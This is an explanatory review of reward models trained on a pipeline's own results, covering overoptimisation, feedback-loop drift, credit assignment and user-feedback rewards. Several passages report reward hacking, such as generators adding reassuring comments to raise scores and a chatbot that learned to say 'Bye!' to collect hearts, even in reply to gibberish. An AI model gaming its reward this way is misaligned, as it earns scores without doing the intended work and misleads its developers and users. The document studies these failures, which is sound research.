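# Reward models trained on a pipeline's own results: methods, feedback loops and drift

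## The generator, the scorer and the results that come back

A reward model is a machine-learning model that rates another model's output with a number. Developers use the ratings to pick the best of several outputs and to train the model that produced them. The practice spread with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became a standard way to train chatbots. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide RLHF into three steps that developers usually repeat: people judge a model's outputs, a reward model learns to imitate those judgements, and developers train the original model to score well. Many developers now also use feedback from what happens to an output afterwards, such as whether code passes its tests or whether a user keeps an edit.

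Such a system has two trained parts. The generator, called the policy in reinforcement-learning papers, produces outputs. The scorer, also called a reward model or a verifier, rates them. The downstream result is what people or programs observe after an output goes through the rest of the pipeline. When developers retrain the scorer on downstream results and then train the generator on the new scores, each model affects the other's training data, so an error in one can pass to the other and back.

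### One bug, eight patches

A software team that fixes bugs with AI gives a simple case. Its loop runs as follows:

1. The generator writes eight candidate patches for one bug report.
2. The scorer gives each patch a number.
3. The team sends the highest-scoring patch onwards. It may also train the generator on all eight numbers, so that high-scoring kinds of patch become more likely.
4. The test suite runs on the chosen patch, and an engineer merges or rejects it.
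5. The team files the result beside the patch and, after some thousands of bugs, retrains the scorer on the file.
6. The new scorer replaces the old one, and the loop starts again.

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) built a scorer much like this one. They ran coding agents on software issues, labelled each attempt by whether it passed the tests supplied with the issue, and trained a 30-billion-parameter model to predict that label by answering YES or NO. The score is the share of probability the model puts on YES. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues, the generator Qwen3-Coder-Flash solved 51.6% of the issues, which rose to 62.0% when the scorer picked the top-rated of 32 attempts.

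A good scorer can still miss much of the possible gain. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports a test on the same issues, with one candidate patch per issue from each of three generators. The candidates solved 76.1% of issues on average, the scorer's choices solved 78.2%, and a perfect chooser would have solved 84.4%. The scorer therefore captured about a quarter of the possible gain over the average. *LatentSift* (2026) calls the scorer's rate Best@3 and the perfect chooser's rate the Pass@3 ceiling.

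### Turning results into scores

Shum and colleagues trained on single attempts with a pass or a fail. The more common method uses pairs. Suppose the team's first-choice patch fails, the runner-up goes to the tests in its place, and it passes. The team now has a winner and a loser for the same bug. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns their scores into a probability. If the winner has score a and the loser score b, then

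P(winner preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

and the training loss is −ln P, which is small when the scorer gave the observed winner a high probability.

If the passing patch scores 2 and the failing one scores 1, P is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, P would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Each training step raises the passing patch's score relative to the failing one's, with a gradient proportional to 1 − P, so the gradient is about 2.7 times as large when the pair is misordered.

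The formula uses only the difference a − b, so adding 10 to the score of every patch for one bug doesn't change the result. A score of 2 on one bug therefore may not mean the same as a 2 on another. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, count this among the main weaknesses of such scorers and argue that scores should be calibrated instead, so that, for example, about 80% of the outputs that score 0.8 turn out to be correct.

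Calibration hardly matters when a scorer picks one patch out of eight, because halving every score leaves the same patch on top. It matters in training because the size of a score sets the size of the change to the generator, so a score of 0.9 for a patch with a 60% chance of success produces a change of the wrong size. Shum and colleagues compared two scorers that improved selection almost equally, by 4.7% and 4.5%. When they used each one to train a generator, the first led to steady improvement and the second to collapse, which shows that success at selection is a poor guide to whether a scorer is safe to train against. The first scorer had about a third of the calibration error, but it was also better at separating good attempts from bad across the whole range, so the comparison doesn't show which property mattered more.

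### Turning scores into a new generator

In training, the generator's weights change so that patches with above-average scores become more likely and the rest less likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting version. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, give the usual form:

reward = score − β × ln(p_new / p_old)

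Here p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the generator under training and its starting version assign to the same patch, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a patch 100 times as likely, the logarithm is 4.6, and with β at 0.1 the penalty lowers the patch's score by 0.46. The average of that logarithm over everything the new generator writes is the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the generator's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting version.

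Selection also changes the output probabilities, even though it doesn't change the generator's weights. Choosing the best of n outputs gives a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n from the generator's original distribution, which is 1.2 nats for the team's best-of-eight rule.

The penalty measures how far the generator moves, but not in which direction. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that a generator can adopt a superficial trick, such as a flattering tone, while barely moving in KL terms. For the software team, the trick might be a reassuring comment at the top of each patch. If the scorer rates commented patches higher, the generator can raise its score with almost no added penalty and without changing the code itself. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a generator gets a high score without doing the work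 that the score was supposed to measure.

### The curve that rises and falls

Researchers had long seen generators get worse while their scores improved, but measuring the effect takes a great many human judgements, which are expensive to collect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI used a "gold" scorer with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 pairs of outputs and trained smaller scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised generators against the smaller scorers while recording the scores from both the smaller scorers and the gold one.

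The small scorer's rating kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it at first, reached a peak and then fell. Training past the peak is overoptimisation. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold score set to zero at the start, the curves fitted two simple formulas:

- best-of-n selection: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

In these formulas α and β are constants fitted to each scorer, and this β is unrelated to the penalty strength above. The selection curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted well when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger scorers and more comparisons gave higher peaks. A KL penalty did not, and it made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the training early would have, though the researchers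 warned that this finding might depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall to optimisation pushing the generator towards outputs unlike the examples the scorer was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the scorer will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. The experiment has one large gap, which they acknowledge: the gold scorer is right by definition, whereas real reviewers make mistakes and have habits that a generator can exploit.

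Gathering many times more comparisons in advance lets a team safely optimise only a little further. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score that a generator could reach grew roughly as the square root of log M, which increases by only about 40% over that 500-fold range. For the smallest scorers a plain logarithm fits nearly as well, but growth in proportion to M, or to its square root, fits badly.

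The alternative is to collect new comparisons from the generator as it changes and retrain the scorer on them. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that splitting the same total distance d evenly across k rounds raises the final gold score by βd ln k. They assumed, without testing, that α and β stay the same for every new scorer and that the distances from each round sum to d.

Wolf and colleagues ran the rounds, again with a large scorer in place of people. With a single round, the true score dropped below zero once the generator had moved about 200 nats. After four rounds it stayed positive at that distance, as long as each round restarted the generator from its original weights. The gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The generator had only 410 million parameters, so the number of useful rounds may differ in larger systems,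 but the improvement over a single round supports running several, as most developers already do.

### A stale scorer and a self-shaped one

Retraining deals with one fault and exposes the system to another, and it is easy to run the two together.

The first fault is in the frozen scorer. The software team trained it on patches from an earlier version of the generator. The generator has since changed, so the scorer now rates kinds of patches that were not in its training data. The team lacks on-policy data, meaning outputs from the current generator.

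Frozen scorers go stale at quite different rates. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) froze a scorer that had learned from checked answers to mathematics problems, then trained a generator on its scores with no KL penalty. The raw score did not work, because the scorer marked long answers down and the generator shortened its answers by 73% within 100 steps. With a correction for length, accuracy on a set of competition problems rose to 29.2%, above the 25.0% peak from training on checked answers, then fell as answer length drifted. Li and colleagues next reduced the corrected score to pass or fail, so that the generator gained nothing by pushing it higher. The scorer's ability to rank answers then held steady for 310 steps. However, that generator improved only slightly, from 40.0% to 41.1% average accuracy over four test sets.

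Agnihotri and Kapoor also froze a scorer for 100 steps and checked its calibration on the generator's current answers. On the main problem set, the calibration error stayed low, at 0.074, where zero is perfect. In a separate run on problems that the generator mostly failed, the scorer predicted an average success rate of 0.28, but the true rate was 0.17. A frozen scorer can appear well calibrated on average and still overrate the generator on hard problems, where there is most to learn.

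The second fault affects a scorer that the team does retrain. Its new data come from a generator that trained on its previous scores. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) named the general effect. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's input data that the algorithm itself causes. A crash predictor that learned from summer driving faces an ordinary shift when it snows, because it didn't cause the snow. A news recommender that drives moderate readers away causes its own shift, and afterwards it predicts the remaining readers' clicks more accurately. The effect can be welcome, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts.

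Casper and colleagues applied the idea to scorers in 2023. They wrote that a scorer that learns only from old data is likely to generalise badly, while one that learns jointly with the generator is prone to this self-made shift: "Features with overestimated rewards will become gradually more present in the feedback data", while those with underestimated rewards disappear from it. The errors can build up, and they are hard to correct through feedback once the generator has stopped producing varied alternatives. They nonetheless class the problem as tractable, meaning that better methods could solve it within RLHF.

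This could happen with the team's patches. Suppose the first scorer rates long patches a little too high and short ones a little too low. Training makes long patches more common, and the patch sent to the tests is usually long. If long patches fail, the next retraining can lower their scores. But short patches are rarely tested, so their scores stay too low, and after a few rounds the generator may hardly write any. If the reviewers also like long patches, the results will reinforce the scorer's mistake.

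Wang and colleagues call the mutual adjustment evaluator-policy co-adaptation, and hypothesise that it often stabilises a scorer's blind spots instead of removing them. Whether repeated rounds settle down at all depends on how sharply the data change in response to each new scorer. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes one way training can go wrong when a scorer learns to tell a student model's answers from a teacher's. If only the student's latest answers serve as bad examples, a failure that is absent from the latest batch drops out of the scorer's training, even when the student can still produce it. The paper proposes mixing a pool of earlier answers into each round.

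The two faults need different checks. The team can find a stale scorer by comparing its scores with test results on this week's patches. A scorer with the second fault may pass that check, because it can be well calibrated on everything the generator still writes. The team has to deliberately test a few low-scoring short patches to catch its mistake about them.

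## Turning a pipeline's final result into a score for one component

The software team's generator wrote each patch alone, so a failed test clearly counted against it. Many AI products divide the work among several components. Suppose the team's pipeline now has a locator that picks the files to change, a writer that drafts the patch, and a reviser that tidies it before the tests run. When the tests fail, any of the three could be the cause. For example, the locator may have picked the wrong file, or the writer may have drafted a bad patch for the right one.

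Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each part contributed to a shared result. *Graph-based Target Back-Propagation for Context Adaptation in Multi-LLM Agentic Systems* (2026) traces it to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky. Giving every part equal credit takes the least computation. *AEL* (2026), whose agent has a planner, a set of tools and a memory, does this in its main version and defines finer measures for comparison. Counterfactual credit is the drop in the result when a default version replaces one module. Shapley credit, an idea from game theory, averages how much a module adds to the result across every combination of the other modules. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) counts 56 core methods of credit assignment for language models, including versions of counterfactual and Shapley credit.

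Counterfactual and Shapley credit can differ a good deal. Suppose the pipeline fixes 40% of bugs with its old locator and writer, still 40% with either one upgraded, and 70% with both upgraded. Removing either upgrade lowers the fix rate by 30 points, so the counterfactual credits add up to 60 points for a gain of 30. Shapley credit gives each upgrade 15 points, but it requires a result for every combination of old and upgraded modules, which means 8 results for three modules and 1,024 for ten.

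Both measures also need fresh runs for every new output, which is too slow for a team that wants to train a component on thousands of outputs. The team can instead train a scorer to predict the result. But *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) points out that assigning credit more finely usually requires extra models, labels or runs, and that the wrong component can still get the blame.

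### A scorer for each component

In *OPTIMAS* (2025), Wu, Sarthi and colleagues train one scorer, which they call a local reward function, for each component of a pipeline. They want each scorer to have a property called local-global alignment:

if r(x, A) ≥ r(x, B), then E[R | A] ≥ E[R | B]

Here x is the component's input, A and B are two possible outputs, and r is the local score. E[R | A] is the average final result when the rest of the pipeline continues from A. If the locator's scorer gives one list of files a higher score than another, the higher-scoring list should lead to passing tests at least as often. The average depends on the current later components, so a list of ten files may suit a writer that handles long inputs well but hurt one that doesn't.

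Optimas collects training data for a component as follows:

1. It runs the pipeline up to that component and saves the input.
2. It samples two different outputs from the component.
3. It runs the rest of the pipeline from each output, holding everything else fixed, and averages the final results.
4. It labels the output with the higher average as the winner.
5. It trains the scorer on the pair with the same Bradley-Terry loss that the team used for whole patches.

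All the scorers share one language model with 8 billion parameters, and each has its own small output layer. Once the scorers are ready, the team can improve the locator against its scorer without running the writer, the reviser or the tests. For a prompted model, Optimas tries several prompts and keeps the one with the highest average score. For a component with trainable weights, it uses reinforcement learning. For a choice among models or settings, it samples higher-scoring options more often.

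### How often the worse output wins

The labels are noisy because later components behave randomly. Suppose file list A truly leads to a fix 60% of the time and list B 50% of the time, and the team runs each five times. B will succeed more often than A in 26% of such comparisons and the two will tie in 24%, so A will win only about half.

| Runs of each list | A wins | Tie | B wins | Wrong labels if ties are dropped |
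|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 5 | 50% | 24% | 26% | 34% |
| 20 | 68% | 10% | 21% | 24% |
| 100 | 91% | 2% | 7% | 7% |

These wrong labels do less harm than it might seem from the table. Among pairs with one run each and no tie, A wins 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the same 60% if each list's score is the logarithm of its odds of success, which is 0.41 for A and 0 for B. With enough pairs, a scorer would therefore learn the right order even from single runs.

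"Enough" may be a large number. Wu and colleagues ran each candidate once on one of their test systems and began with 60 pairs per component. If every pair were as close as A and B, about 30 would tie, and about 12 of the remaining 30 would have the wrong label. Many real pairs are further apart and easier to label.

Averaging over more runs can't correct a faulty final check. If the tests pass a broken patch every time, the patch will get a high average score however many runs the team does.

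### When another component changes

Wu and colleagues give two reasons why a local scorer can become wrong even when its own component hasn't changed. After an update to the writer, the same file lists may lead to different final results, so the locator's scorer has learned from outdated labels. The reviser also starts to receive patches unlike those in its scorer's training data.

The reviser's scorer is stale in the sense of the previous section, and unfamiliar inputs might reveal this. The locator's scorer has a problem that is harder to detect, because its inputs look the same as before. If the old writer worked best with one file and the new one works best with five, the scorer will still score one file higher.

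Optimas therefore updates the scorers whenever it adopts a change. It collects a small batch of new pairs from the current pipeline and trains on them together with a buffer of earlier pairs. The buffer steadies training and reduces the number of pipeline runs needed, but it may contain labels that the latest change has made wrong. Rerunning the later components could refresh those labels, but would lose much of the saving in runs.

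However well a change scores, Optimas keeps it only if it improves the pipeline's final result on a validation set, which held 20 examples in the experiments. This rule protects the pipeline from a badly misaligned scorer, but the test is coarse. On a pass-or-fail measure, each example counts for five percentage points, so a useless change can pass by luck. Wu and colleagues report an average rise of 41.7% on the validation sets. Because those same examples decided which changes to keep, results on separate test data are a better measure of the improvement.

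The final result can also be used directly in the training reward. *Joint Optimization of Multi-agent Memory System* (2026) compares agents trained on local rewards, on a shared reward for the final result, and on both. Using both matched or beat either reward alone on three accuracy measures, with gains of at most five points. Weighting the shared reward by each agent's contribution improved the results further.

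### What the theorems assume

Wu and colleagues prove two results about their method. The first is that the scorer that minimises the pairwise loss is a rescaled version of the expected final result, and so satisfies the alignment property. The proof assumes that an output's chance of getting the winner's label follows a logistic curve in the difference between the two outputs' expected results. The result applies to a scorer with unlimited data and enough flexibility to fit them.

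The second result is that the updates converge to a configuration that no change to a single component can improve. This holds if each component has a unique best setting when the others stay fixed, every update finds that setting, and the continuous settings meet a technical condition. The final configuration may still be poor. In the earlier example, upgrading the locator or the writer alone brought no gain, so Optimas would reject both changes and leave the pipeline at 40% when 70% was possible. Convergence to the best overall configuration requires a further condition on the shape of the objective.

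Even a scorer that ranks outputs correctly can favor a change that lowers the pipeline's average result. Suppose a new prompt raises the local score by 3 on one bug and lowers it by 1 on each of two others, while the true chance of a fix rises by 10 percentage points on the first bug and falls by 10 on each of the others. The average score goes up but the pipeline gets worse, although the scorer ranked the outputs correctly on all three bugs. One step of the proof assumes that a higher average score means a higher score on almost every input, which doesn't follow. A scorer proportional to the expected result, as in the first theorem, would avoid the problem. The size of the scores therefore matters even in a method that learns only from comparisons.

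### Results on five systems

Wu and colleagues tested Optimas on five pipelines, each with three to five components, and compared it with the unoptimised pipelines and several other methods. Among these, TextGrad revises prompts using a language model's criticism, DSPy searches over prompts, and hierarchical behaviour cloning trains components to imitate outputs from successful runs. LLMSelector, which picks a model for each component, applied to only one pipeline.

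| Test | Task | Optimas result | Reported relative gain | Pairs the scorers ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Recommend the next product | 24.2% | 14.3% | 84.9% |
| PubMedQA | Answer medical questions | 69.1% | 1.8% | 65.3% |
| STaRK-Prime | Search biomedical records | 50.5% | 22.1% | 76.6% |
| HotpotQA | Answer questions from several documents | 50.5% | 12.4% | 72.4% |
| BigCodeBench | Write code that passes tests | 38.9% | 9.0% | 90.6% |

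Optimas reports an average gain of 11.92% over the best baseline, but its Amazon figure doesn't use the highest baseline. Using the highest baseline on every test lowers the average to roughly 11%. Some of the gains rest on few examples. On the 99 Amazon test cases, Optimas got about 24 right and the unoptimised pipeline got 21.

On that test, TextGrad and DSPy changed only the last component's prompt, while Optimas also trained the two models before it. In all the tests, the researchers turned off DSPy's use of worked examples, so it tuned only instructions. The results support Optimas as a complete method, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from the local scorers.

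In a smaller, more direct test of the scorers, the researchers trained scorers of varying accuracy for one component of the Amazon pipeline and one of the HotpotQA pipeline, then optimised each component once against each of its scorers. More accurate scorers improved the final result more, while poor ones improved it little or made it worse. Across the five systems, the trained scorers ranked an average of 78.0% of pairs correctly, while GPT-4o, prompted with 20 examples, ranked 49.5% correctly, about the same as guessing.

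The HotpotQA scorer had learned to give short answers higher scores. Optimising for its scores changed a request for "a short answer" into a limit of ten words, and the pipeline's final score rose from 0.32 to 0.36. This bias helped because correct answers in that test are usually short, but it would do harm in a pipeline whose users needed explanations.

None of the experiments compares Optimas with and without updates to the scorers, so they don't show how much the updates matter. The closest test varied the number of new inputs per update on HotpotQA. The final score was 0.277 with 10 inputs, 0.282 with 20, 0.266 with 30 and 0.253 with 40, and the researchers conclude that about 20 are enough. Those differences are small compared with the effect of changing the number of candidate prompts, which moved the score between 0.19 and 0.30 with no clear trend. The case for updating the scorers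 rests mainly on the argument that they become inaccurate without updates.

### Reasoning steps as components

A chain of reasoning resembles a pipeline in which each step is a component and the final answer is the shared result. To score a step, developers have a language model, called the completer, continue from that step many times. If M of N continuations reach the right answer, the step's estimated score is M/N. This repeated random sampling is called Monte Carlo estimation. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes this method as the basis of several earlier systems, including Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM. A scorer trained on these estimates is called a process reward model.

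*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two ways to turn the count into a label. A soft label is the fraction of continuations that succeed, M/N, while a hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. A step is more likely to get a hard label of 1 as the number of continuations grows. For example, a step with a 10% chance of leading to the right answer gets a 1 about 57% of the time with 8 continuations and about 97% with 32.

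The count estimates the completer's chance of success from that point, as *SCAN* (2025) explains, so neither label measures whether the step itself is correct. A weak completer may fail after a good step, and a strong one may notice a mistake and recover from it. The labels therefore depend on which model finishes the work, just as the locator's score depends on the writer. If the completer is the generator in training, the labels also change as it improves, which is one reason to update step scorers during training, as PRIME does.

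Small samples also add noise. Many scorers treat the fraction of successes as the true probability, and *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) warns that this can lead them to fit chance variation. It proposes training on the count, M successes out of N, because 1 out of 2 is much weaker evidence than 50 out of 100.

The method also takes a lot of compute, since running eight continuations from each of 20 steps means 160 runs for a single solution. A common shortcut is to look for the first wrong step, then label every step before it correct and every step after it incorrect.

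### Research ideas and the cost of testing them

Running the rest of a pipeline takes little work when it means a few more model calls, but for a research idea it means doing the research. Good labels are therefore especially scarce for research ideas, and a reliable scorer would be especially valuable.

People's opinions of untested ideas are a poor substitute for the results of testing them. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea in natural language processing, without saying whether a person or an AI agent had written it. They spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the idea and writing a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

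Reviewers preferred the AI's ideas before the experiments were run. Afterward, the AI ideas' score for effectiveness fell from 6.00 to 4.13 on a ten-point scale, while the human ideas' score fell only from 4.83 to 4.78. Scores for AI ideas fell more than those for human ideas on all four measures, and these differences were statistically significant. After the experiments, the difference between the scores for human and AI ideas was not significant when the researchers counted each idea once.

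The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the gap may be a different size for newer models. The problem for a scorer is more general, because scores before and after the work correlated only weakly in most cases. A scorer that had learned to imitate the earlier scores would have predicted little about the results. It would also have overrated the AI's ideas in particular, which are the kind a generator in training would supply.

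In *IDEAREWARD*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead judged ideas by later evidence, using peer reviews and citation counts. A language model extracted the ideas from published papers and conference submissions, and the team used the reviews and citations to form pairs for comparison. They trained a scorer on 19,670 pairs, including synthetic comparisons. It chose the better-reviewed idea 67.8% of the time and the more-cited one 72.4% of the time. The best of 23 other evaluators reached 62.8% and 60.6%.

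These labels record how readers received a paper, which can differ from how well the idea worked. The descriptions come from finished papers, so they may include improvements the researchers made during the project. In a check of 200 cases, human judgements of the ideas matched the paper-level labels 84.5% of the time.

On 50 pairs that set a human-written idea against an AI-written one, two versions of the scorer agreed with the experts 98% and 100% of the time. General-purpose reward models agreed only 8% to 41% of the time, because they strongly favoured AI writing. The new scorer's training data included human-versus-AI pairs, so it may partly have learned to recognise whether a human or an AI wrote the idea, although Xin and colleagues report checks against simple shortcuts.

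Every idea in the researchers' final test came from an AI, so the scorer couldn't use authorship to choose between them. For each of 60 topics, the scorer and three other models each chose one of seven ideas, and two experts compared the choices. Excluding ties, the experts preferred the scorer's choice over GPT-5.5's in 63.3% of comparisons, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nobody carried out the ideas, and the researchers say the test doesn't guarantee a project's success.

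Some machine learning ideas take little enough computing to test automatically. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a written idea into code, runs the experiment and returns the result. They tested ideas for two tasks, improving the training of a small mathematics model and training a small language model to a lower loss in a fixed time. They then used the results as rewards to train a 30-billion-parameter model to generate ideas.

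The average reward rose on both tasks, from 0.253 to 0.343 on the mathematics task and from 0.194 to 0.246 on the language-model task, but the best idea in each round did not improve. On the language-model task, two simple changes accounted for 51 of the 128 ideas at the start and 119 at the end.

The scoring rule helps to explain this, because an idea scored zero if its code failed to run. The generator could therefore raise its average by proposing changes that were easy to implement. Even after training, the average idea scored lower than the unmodified code, which would have scored 0.480 on the mathematics task and 0.307 on the other. Much of the gain may have come from fewer failed runs. The generator also produced shorter reasoning. The researchers suspect that longer reasoning led to more complicated ideas, which failed more often.

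Evolutionary search did better than training with the same testing system. It leaves the generator's weights unchanged and adds successful ideas to the next prompt. Within ten rounds, it raised accuracy on the mathematics task from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% of the best student in a Stanford course. It also cut the time to train the language model to a set standard from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, though the best human solution took 2.1. Results kept improving when Claude Opus 4.5 ran the search but levelled off early with the other two models. The comparison with training is loose because the search used stronger models, but it suggests that real results are useful for finding a few excellent ideas and that training on their average is a poor way to find them.

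### Choosing the reward function by its results

Short experiments can also test the reward function itself. Developers now use language models to write several candidate functions for a robot task, and must then choose which to train on. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHYVE*, make several copies of a partly trained controller, train each briefly on a different candidate, and compare them all by the same task result. Because the copies start out identical, differences in earlier training can't affect the comparison.

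Which candidate reward function won depended on how capable the controller already was and how long the trial runs lasted. In a simulated robot-arm task with three candidates, comparisons after 500 training steps were too close and unstable to trust. After 1,000 steps, one candidate won every repeat when the trials lasted 200 or 400 updates. After 1,500 steps, one candidate always won in trials of 100 updates, and another always won in trials of 400. A reward that gives frequent hints may help a controller early in training but later steer it away from the task, so a short trial can favour a function that is wrong for the rest of training.

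The researchers therefore tried a schedule that began with a hint-giving reward and switched to one closer to the real task. Average peak success over eight runs was 0.389 with this schedule and 0.215 with the task reward alone, but the runs varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.305). The relative difference was larger at the end of training, when success was 0.163 with the schedule and 0.022 with the task reward alone.

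Part of the advantage in peak success may come from extra computation. When the researchers added as much training with the task reward as the trials had used, peak success rose to 0.339, though final success stayed near 0.02. A longer warm-up removed most of the gain in peak success, and methods that kept switching to the recent winner did worse than never switching.

The trials are useful only on tasks of moderate difficulty. Every method reached the maximum score on a ball-balancing task. None of them learned to succeed on a cube-stacking task, so the trials there gave no basis for a ranking.

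## Reward models trained on what users do

The software team can run its tests on any patch, but no test suite exists for a comforting reply or an advertising slogan. Companies that sell such products therefore often train reward models on users' reactions, such as whether they click, keep watching, press a heart, complain or leave. These reactions cost almost nothing to collect and come from the people who use the product. But most outputs get no clear reaction, and people react for many reasons besides quality.

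### From a heart to a label

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its chatbot on the Love reaction, a heart that users can add to a reply by pressing and holding it. Users add one to about 0.1% of replies. The team chose hearts partly because they correlated with users coming back. Users whose rate of giving hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of using the chatbot in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The link may not be causal, since people who already like a chatbot may both give hearts and come back.

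The team turned hearts into a scorer as follows:

1. It took replies from the chatbot's logs, each with up to ten turns of the conversation before it.
2. It labelled a reply 1 if the user had added a heart and 0 otherwise.
3. It increased the share of replies with hearts to 10% of a million examples, because a model sees too few successes at 0.1%.
4. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the label.

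A label of 0 means only that nobody pressed the heart. The reply may have been excellent.

The third step also inflates the scores. It makes the odds of a heart about 111 times as high in the training data as in real use, so without a correction, a reply with a true 1% chance of a heart would score about 53%. The scorer's average for the original chatbot was 0.022, about 22 times the real heart rate. The inflation doesn't change the order of the replies, but it means the scores can't be used as probabilities.

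A heart also applies to only one reply, while the Bradley-Terry method needs two replies to the same prompt. Han and colleagues tested how much this matters on a public set of paired preferences. They discarded one reply from each pair and trained on the remaining replies, each labeled a success or a failure. Accuracy at picking the better reply fell by only 3%, and the gap narrowed as the data grew.

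Given one reply that had received a heart and one that hadn't, the finished scorer rated the first higher 85% of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from recognising the type of conversation, because hearts are concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. More impressively, the scorer's average scores for ten earlier chatbot versions had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes Meta had measured in live tests in how often users gave hearts. However, none of those versions had been trained against the scorer.

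### Mixing hearts with other rewards

To train its chatbots, Meta combined the heart scorer with one for helpfulness and one for safety, both trained on expert annotators' comparisons. Each scorer rated replies to its own set of prompts, and a weight set how much each task counted. Han and colleagues kept helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, then tried three weights for hearts. They compared the resulting chatbots in an A/B test, which assigns users to versions at random, with at least a million prompts for each version.

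| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The moderate version's gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. That interval is calculated as if every prompt were independent, but one user may send many, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

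The aggressive version of the chatbot learned to say goodbye because replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have a heart in the training data. People often press the heart as they leave. When a user typed gibberish, this version answered "Bye!" and wished them a good day, turn after turn. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking and report none in the moderate version. Compared with the baseline, however, the moderate version already used "bye" almost three times as often, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions.

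The goodbyes probably drew few of the extra hearts. "Bye" appeared in about 20,800 more replies per million from the aggressive version. If those replies still drew hearts at twice the average rate, they would account for about 21 of the 280 additional hearts. Most of the gain must have come from something else, and the researchers think it was tone. Replies became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

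This differs from the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, because users did give more hearts, as the scorer predicted. The mistake was treating a heart as a sign of a good reply. Retraining the scorer on new hearts wouldn't fix this, because users do give hearts to well-timed goodbyes.

Helpfulness fell as the weight on hearts rose. For two replies to the same prompt, a gap of 0.25 on a Bradley-Terry scale means the scorer predicts a 56% chance that people will prefer the baseline's reply. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score, so that a goodbye would count only where it made sense. They didn't test this, and they don't report whether users of the more cheerful versions came back more often.

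### Fifteen versions of a chat model

Another Meta team ran the loop for much longer. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe fifteen versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it. Each round went roughly like this:

1. The team released a version and collected conversations from users and from its own testers.
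2. Paid annotators compared replies to those conversations.
3. The team retrained its reward models on the comparisons.
4. It trained the next version, partly by imitating high-scoring replies and partly by reinforcement learning.
5. It tested that version on live users for seven days.

The main scorer therefore learned from annotators. Users supplied the conversations, the final test and some weaker signals, such as whether they wrote again within ten minutes. Smaller models learned to predict those signals.

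The team measured engagement by breadth, the average share of users who are active in a given period, and depth, the amount of activity per active user. The win rates below show how often the reward model preferred the new version's reply to the previous version's.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
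| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

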